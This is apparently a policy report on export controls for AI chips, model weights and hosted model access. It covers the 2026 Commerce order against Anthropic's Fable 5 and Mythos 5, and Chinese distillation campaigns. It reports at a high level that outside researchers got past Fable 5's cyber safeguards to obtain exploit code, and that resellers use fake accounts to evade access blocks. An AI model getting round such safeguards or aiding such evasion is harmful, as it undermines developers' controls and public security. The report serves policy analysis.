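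The threshold is easier to check than the recommender exception, because a provider can count chips from its own records. A Chinese social media company could train a recommender one week and a language model the next on the same chips, and the provider might have to look at the company's code to tell which it was training.

### Computing power outside the rule

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to the export of chips and their transfer within a foreign country, so, as the National Law Review explains, its text does not prohibit a Chinese company from renting the same chips in an American data centre. American officials can investigate such a data centre more easily than one in Johor, but the gap is odd for a rule meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with American computing power. The customer-identification proposal of 2024 would have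 covered these rentals.

The rule does not cover weaker chips either. Aggregate TPP counts only chips and servers on the control list, so a data centre could combine many unlisted chips without getting closer to the threshold. This would cost more in electricity and networking and be less practical for training a very large model.

The foreign direct product rule still covers many foreign-made chips. Such a chip stays under US jurisdiction when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. In May 2025, BIS extended this reasoning to China's own chips, warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach US rules because Huawei had probably obtained them with the help of American technology.

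That view would be difficult to enforce against a data centre in Malaysia that bought only Chinese chips. The operator would not need Nvidia's approval or future American deliveries, so BIS would lose its main leverage. If the chips used no American technology at all, BIS would have no jurisdiction over them under the EAR. Allies' current laws would not solve this, since their controls on services mostly concern weapons. A coalition could ask the Malaysian government to regulate the data centre, but Malaysia would have to give up the business voluntarily.

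## Can model weights be controlled when they can be copied?

Chip controls work partly because chips are heavy, scarce and slow to make. A model's weights are a file of numbers, so controls on them can't rely on these properties once someone outside the developer has a copy.

### A file compared with a chip

The size of the file depends on how many parameters (learned numbers) the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Take a model with one trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each:

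- File size: 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits.
- Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second, a fast home connection: 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.
- Transfer time at 10 gigabits per second: about 27 minutes.

The file would fit on a portable drive lighter than a phone. Storing the parameters as 8-bit numbers would halve the file size and transfer time, usually with little loss of quality. By contrast, a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs more than 1,600 tonnes of servers. These have to pass through ports where customs officers can open the crates.

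Downloads don't pass through customs, and encrypted weights look like any other encrypted traffic. A theft may also go unnoticed because the developer still has the original. Chips eventually fail and must be replaced, but a file can be copied indefinitely. A government can order websites to remove a leaked model, but it can't recover copies people have already saved.

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a 2-terabyte model takes at least 25 of them. Those fit in four standard servers, few enough to smuggle. Serving millions of users would take many thousands of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a stolen model is used, but they probably can't stop one team of hackers from using it.

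### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the only general control on weights so far, entry 4E091 on the US control list. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model, counted towards the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data and, if that model's weights were unpublished, the operations that trained it. Otherwise a developer could have stayed under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers.

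According to Mondaq, BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria in January 2025, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, was about five times over the threshold.

A developer needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would presume denial for most destinations and approval for 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or one of those allies could often use a licence exception instead, which let them keep the weights anywhere outside China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, if the site met certain security standards. Eligibility depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered, so a Brazilian company could not use the exception even in an allied country such as the Netherlands. The rule also exempted employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement,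 so an American developer did not need a licence for each foreign engineer who could access the weights.

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights too. The rule treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If a French company trained a sufficiently large model in France on Nvidia chips, the weights would come under the EAR and remain there even after further training on other chips.

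The rule did not restrict access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. A company in Delhi could therefore use an American model whose weights it was not allowed to hold.

### Why the control shrinks as open models improve

Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that open models helped safety researchers and small companies, such as makers of translation software, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The entry also did not cover a published model that a company had fine-tuned and kept private, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

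BIS also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. In effect, the entry covered a closed model only if:

training operations ≥ the higher of 10^26 and N

N is the number of operations needed to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. BIS wrote that N should not fall when methods improved, so the threshold could only rise.

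Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match. A closed American model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would then no longer need a licence, and the allowance for fine-tuning open models would rise to 10^26. Exempting the closed model makes sense if it is weaker than the open one, but it might be better despite its smaller training run, because leading developers keep some of their methods secret.

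Even without the exclusion for open models, a threshold based on training operations misses some capable models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 using about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't count as training.

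BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures. The proxy is practical because developers set a computing budget before training and so know early whether they will need a licence. Tests of what a model can do address the concern more directly, but they come after the weights exist, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

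BIS never enforced the entry, but until it deleted the text in November 2026, it could have revived the control without writing a new rule. Reviving it now would require one. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

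The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China contains a narrower restriction on weights. The National Law Review reports that cloud companies receiving H200-class chips under it must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. BIS can withhold further chips from a company that breaks the promise.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The closest precedent is the American attempt to restrict encryption software. Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. For mass-market products, it generally allowed exports only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape made a separate version of its web browser with weaker encryption for users outside the United States. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used the university's computers to find a 40-bit key among about a trillion possible values in three and a half hours.

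Export controls didn't stop strong encryption from spreading. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case without charges. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters later exported its human-readable source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

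The United States also tried to control encryption through a coalition. In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they exempted software in the public domain, much as BIS later exempted published weights. The following year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

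In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing, gave up most of the controls. Companies could sell retail products of any strength to most of the world after a one-time technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was. The encryption entry that BIS reprinted in its 2025 framework still covers many products with keys above 56 bits, although most mass-market software is exempt from its strictest requirements.

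Weights are harder to reproduce than encryption software. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Controls on weights therefore have a better chance of working before a leak, but after one they have the same problem as the encryption controls, because the weights can be copied.

### Are weights protected speech?

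The encryption controls led to two court cases on whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) because officials had too much discretion and courts had too little power to review their decisions.

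The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion in September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do things. But the court recognised that national security could justify some restrictions. It sent the case back for reconsideration under new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful.

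Those who think weights are speech can argue that weights, like source code, let researchers study how a model works and share improvements to it. The Sixth Circuit's ruling suggests that weights don't lose protection just because a computer can run them. A licence requirement for publishing them might also have the flaws the Ninth Circuit identified, since Congress has limited the courts' power to review export decisions.

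The opposing argument is that people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks. Programmers write source code line by line, whereas training produces the weights. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code and did not say that all software was expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

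No appeals court appears to have ruled on model weights. A licence requirement for sending secret weights to one foreign customer would probably survive a legal challenge, since the developer is delivering a product, not addressing the public. A ban on publishing weights would be much easier to challenge. BIS avoided this problem by exempting publication, but that exemption also causes the control's scope to narrow as open models improve. Other members of a coalition would face different legal tests. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, expressly allows restrictions on speech in the interests of national security.

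### Security against theft

Licensing only affects people who ask for permission. If a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, the control mainly blocks lawful customers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs
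- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states
- SL5: those states' highest-priority operations

RAND thought that reaching SL5 would take years of further work and help from national security agencies. States would make the most valuable models high-priority targets, so those models need the protection that is hardest to provide.

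Developers' later standards were still below that level. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for those that could fully automate AI research. The companies set these targets themselves, and outsiders have little evidence on whether they meet them. If China could steal an American model that a company in India could not lawfully receive, a control on weights would mostly restrict the wrong country.

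BIS tried to guard against theft by attaching security conditions to the licence exception for allied companies. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a data centre abroad had to keep covered weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and an outside assessor had to certify its security every year. People who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services could not have unescorted access.

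The data centre also had to limit how fast data could leave. Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For the 2-terabyte file, that speed is about 127 kilobytes per second, or one megabit per second, which is slow even for a home connection. The file's size helps the defender because a thief must either take it slowly or cause an unusual burst of traffic, but it doesn't help against an insider who can plug in a drive.

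These conditions gave allied companies a reason to improve their security, but the rule imposed no such duties on an American developer that kept its weights at home and sought no special status. A coalition that shared weights would need a common minimum standard that applied to the original developer too. Otherwise a thief could choose the least secure site, and one theft would defeat every member's control. Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework that one company's security is worth much less if others don't match it.

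### Open weights from outside the coalition

Good security would not stop a company outside the coalition from giving away a comparable model. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out in June 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July.

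People also use these models widely. According to the same article, Chinese models account for about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to many models. This probably overstates their share of the market, since many customers buy directly from American developers. About 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are based on Alibaba's Qwen family, which may be a better sign of influence.

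A coalition that withholds its members' weights denies others only the lead that the best closed models have over the best open ones. American government evaluators put that lead at roughly six to eight months in mid-2026. If a new model had a dangerous ability, that delay could still give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit, but it would not keep the ability from a rival for long.

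The coalition has few ways to stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Under the foreign direct product rule for weights, the United States could have claimed jurisdiction over a large Chinese model trained on American chips, but publishing the weights would have exempted them. A rule without that exemption would let officials penalise the developer, but they still couldn't recall the file. Chip controls could slow the development of the next model. The Chinese government could also tell its companies to stop publishing, but it would do so for its own reasons.

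Some American lawmakers have proposed restricting the use of Chinese models instead. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would stop federal agencies from using AI made in China and other adversary countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, have banned DeepSeek from official devices.

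These restrictions address different risks depending on where the model runs. An American engineer who pastes controlled chip designs into a chatbot hosted in China may be exporting them illegally. If the engineer runs the same model on the company's own server, the designs can stay there. The remaining risks are hidden flaws or biases in the model and dependence on a Chinese company for the next version. A government can reasonably keep such models out of sensitive systems for those reasons, but doing so doesn't stop China or users in other countries from using them.

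A wider ban would also be hard to enforce, because companies can adapt and rename a model. Officials would have to trace each model's origin, including models made by the coalition's own members. The National Law Review notes that the UAE's K2 Think was built on Qwen and that Singapore's SEA-LION had moved to a Qwen base. Both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

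## Is access to a hosted model an export?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off any user at any time, so hosted access is easier to stop than a shipment of chips or the spread of leaked weights. It is less clear whether export law lets a government order the developer to cut off users, and only one case has raised the question. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

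### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that would use it to defend computer systems, under its Project Glasswing programme. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

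Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The administration learned of their report. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

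On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. A "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

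Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but it had a short list of known customers, while anyone could open an account to use Fable 5.

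Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Accounts of what happened to Mythos 5 differ. Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended. But S&P Global (2026) reported in mid-July that the department had only "partially reversed" the restriction, and the National Law Review wrote later that month that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions. These accounts are compatible if the licence requirement ended while Anthropic kept its own limits on who could use the model, as it had before the letter. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which Glasswing partners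 to add, though, so the limits were not purely its own choice. The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, which makes the exact legal position hard to confirm.

### Releasing a model and answering a query

A company that receives a model's weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards without the developer seeing what the company does. If someone only queries a hosted model, they get just an answer, and the developer can log the exchange or refuse the query.

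Someone who receives a model's weights holds far more data than someone who receives only its answers. An answer of about 700 words is roughly 4 kilobytes, so the 2-terabyte file for a model with a trillion parameters is as big as 500 million such answers. Even a user who collected that many answers would not have the weights.

Users of a hosted model might still get something valuable without having its weights. A developer can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. A single answer can also be dangerous, for example if it contains a working attack on a power company's software.

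In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its dangerous answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick's letter covered all access, which is the hardest of the three to fit into export law.

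### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS notify a company that particular transactions need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

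The act also sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer holds under section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it is unclear whether Commerce could use section 4817 without the usual process. The department could argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent to wait.

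In applying these provisions, Lutnick also went beyond earlier practice by treating the model itself as controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq that the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify any such item. Entry 4E091 would not have solved this problem, since it covered weights but not access over a network.

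Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as technology, since they might contain information needed to develop cyberattack tools that the EAR already cover. The transfer would then be easy to identify, because the user receives the answer. But the control on intrusion software exempts vulnerability reports, and the same answer could help one user report a flaw and another exploit it. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not any category of answers.

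He also treated an answer sent over a network as a release of the model. A deemed export requires a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also support the conclusion that access to a hosted model is not an export, as does the fact that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control remote access.

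The department's best reply is probably that enough answers can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is strong for ordinary users, who send a few questions a day, but weaker for a customer who sends millions to copy the model.

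The essay also raises an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated, which it calls a "plausible out" for Anthropic. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

Finally, Lutnick based a worldwide requirement on a provision about named countries. BIS normally uses is-informed letters for narrower purposes, such as its April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's sales of a single chip, the H20, to China. The Anthropic order applied the same licence requirement to an office worker in Canada and a Chinese intelligence officer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the order's breadth as unprecedented.

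A worldwide rule has a practical justification. A Chinese intelligence service could use an account opened in Germany, or recruit an American company's foreign employee, and Anthropic might never notice. Blocking users who appeared to be in China would have stopped only those who didn't hide their location. But the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a foreign military might misuse, which would leave the provision's list of countries with little purpose.

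### Was the order justified?

The government's case starts with the models' capabilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account could use those abilities. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record provides a factual basis for the risk from foreign military-intelligence services, but questions using that risk to restrict every foreign person.

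Officials also say they tried a milder approach first. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A new regulation would have taken months, while a letter took effect at once. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon.

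Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. It found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, least of all China. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and it chose the tests. But the government has not published evidence that the bypass exposed anything more dangerous.

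Critics also suspect political motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. However, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first, so officials were not concerned only about Anthropic. Still, Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

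The order produced a fix within three weeks and an offer of earlier government access to future models, which is some evidence that it worked as pressure on the developer. There is much less evidence that it kept anything from a foreign intelligence service, since Fable 5 had already been on general sale for three days.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

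The protection for informational materials limits the use of sanctions law to control access to hosted models, and Commerce did not rely on sanctions law in its letter. Sanctions law might otherwise seem a better basis for such controls than the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, whereas the EAR deal mainly with items and technology.

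The court appears not to have ruled on any of this, including the government's authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future customer could bring the same claims but would face the same difficulty if the government withdrew its order before a judge ruled.

The order may therefore influence developers even if it was unlawful. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. A company that depends on selling access can lose a great deal in the weeks before a court hears its case.

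### What allies lost

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. Continuity plans typically cover a supplier's bankruptcy or technical failure, but they had not covered a healthy supplier whose own government ordered it to stop.

The June order made no exception for American allies. British users lost access at the same time as everyone else, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, by contrast, had given 18 allies and partners better terms. When Lutnick eased the June order, he exempted particular organisations rather than countries.

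Lutnick was then travelling with President Trump to the G7 summit in France. At a lunch there with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the National Law Review, Macron expected this to harm both economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

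Trusted access for allies was still up to Washington and Anthropic. Anthropic described the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 as American, and said it was working with the US government to expand access to the programme's other domestic and international partners. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". A European bank might get access this way, but its own government would have no formal part in the decision.

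Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the worldwide shutdown was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American customers lost the models too, which supports his view. But an ally that relies on a model to find flaws in its power grid has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to harm it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A rival to the best AI models would be harder to build, because most countries lack the chips and the specialists.

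### What a workable access control would need

The order failed as a targeted control because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. Checking nationality for hundreds of millions of accounts would be slow and intrusive, and many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are. Approving organisations may work better than checking individual users. In the second letter, Commerce approved an organisation together with its foreign employees, and the organisation already knew who worked for it. This could work for a model with a limited number of customers, such as Mythos 5. For a general product such as Fable 5, it makes more sense to restrict the dangerous functions to verified organisations and leave the rest open. Providers would still need to check for front companies and resellers.

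Officials would also need to define which abilities justify a control. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass of a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Because those companies would be subject to it, governments should also run their own tests.

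In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the tests included 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. One set of vulnerabilities can't represent every kind of attack.

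Still, the results show roughly what an access control could protect in mid-2026. A rule limited to abilities that no downloadable model has could have covered unrestricted use of Mythos 5 but, on Anthropic's evidence, would not have covered what the Amazon researchers found.

The procedure should be public even when the evidence is secret. The four members of Congress asked who decides whether to restore access, by what criteria and how soon, and whether Commerce would apply the same standard to other developers. A published rule could answer those questions without describing how to bypass a model's safeguards. It could also provide for steps short of a shutdown, such as a deadline for a fix or a temporary block on cybersecurity requests. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) identifies the lack of both a standard evaluation process and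 proportionate remedies as the central problem. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to create the framework, which would also settle whether Commerce can license access at all.

Allies would need notice and some assurance that essential users could keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, though they doubt that any guarantee can be fully credible. An agreement could name the hospitals, power companies and cyber agencies that would keep access during a restriction, or at least get time to move to another model. Advance notice is risky because attackers who learned of it could rush to use the model before the restriction began. In June, a confidential call to a few allied cyber agencies some hours ahead would probably have added little to that risk, because the model had already been on sale since Tuesday.

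## What can developers control without a government order?

American developers restricted access to their models long before the June order, without needing new legal powers. A company can usually choose its customers, set conditions in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who break them. Enforcement depends on what the company can find out about its users.

### Country blocks and ownership rules

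OpenAI and Anthropic keep their products out of China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A developer can enforce a country block by checking where a connection comes from and which country issued the customer's phone number or payment card. Some Chinese companies got around Anthropic's block by signing up through subsidiaries in other countries.

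In September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that its terms now bar any company controlled through ownership from an unsupported region such as China, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such regions. For example, a Singaporean subsidiary majority-owned by a Hangzhou company is barred. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls this the first public move of its kind by a major US AI firm and says it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

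Anthropic enforces the rule partly through identity checks. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can ask users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. But many users still get through. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

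Such resellers are called "transfer stations" in China. They open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen cards, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The ownership rule probably works best on established companies that don't want to break a contract openly.

### Vetted partners first

A developer can also release a model only to organisations it has checked. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, and later announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. This is easier to enforce than a country block, because a reseller can't get access just by opening accounts. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 from their answers. But it can only report what it detects, and the use of a partner's stolen password would be harder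 to spot than a fake account.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June worked in a similar way. Mondaq reports that OpenAI previewed the model's capabilities to officials, told them which partners were taking part, and described the limited launch as a short-term step. In September, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on wider sale but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios. There appears to be no public evidence on whether anyone has evaded either restriction.

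Developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own customer checks. These checks remain voluntary, and little is public about how thorough they are. Proxy networks spread their accounts across these clouds and Anthropic's own service, so a ban on one service may leave access open on another.

### How distillation works

Much of the evidence on evasion comes from cases of distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. Answers that show the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

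Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), American complaints are about the volume and targeting of Chinese distillation campaigns. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* adds the safety concern that a copy may have the original's main abilities without its safeguards.

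Controls on weights don't stop distillation, and Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls don't cover it at scale either. For now, developers mostly have to stop it themselves.

### What developers reported in 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using outside routing services and unauthorised resellers to reach its models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to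 Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Fraudulent accounts described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not stated |
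| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

On these figures, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, several times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of that increase may reflect better detection. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

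Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Closing accounts does little to prevent such purchases, because the people who had the conversations may have been legitimate customers.

If Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 150 billion tokens, or around 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale couldn't replace a model's initial training, but it could help a great deal afterwards, when a rival developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools. The rival still needs chips for both stages.

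### How strong is the evidence?

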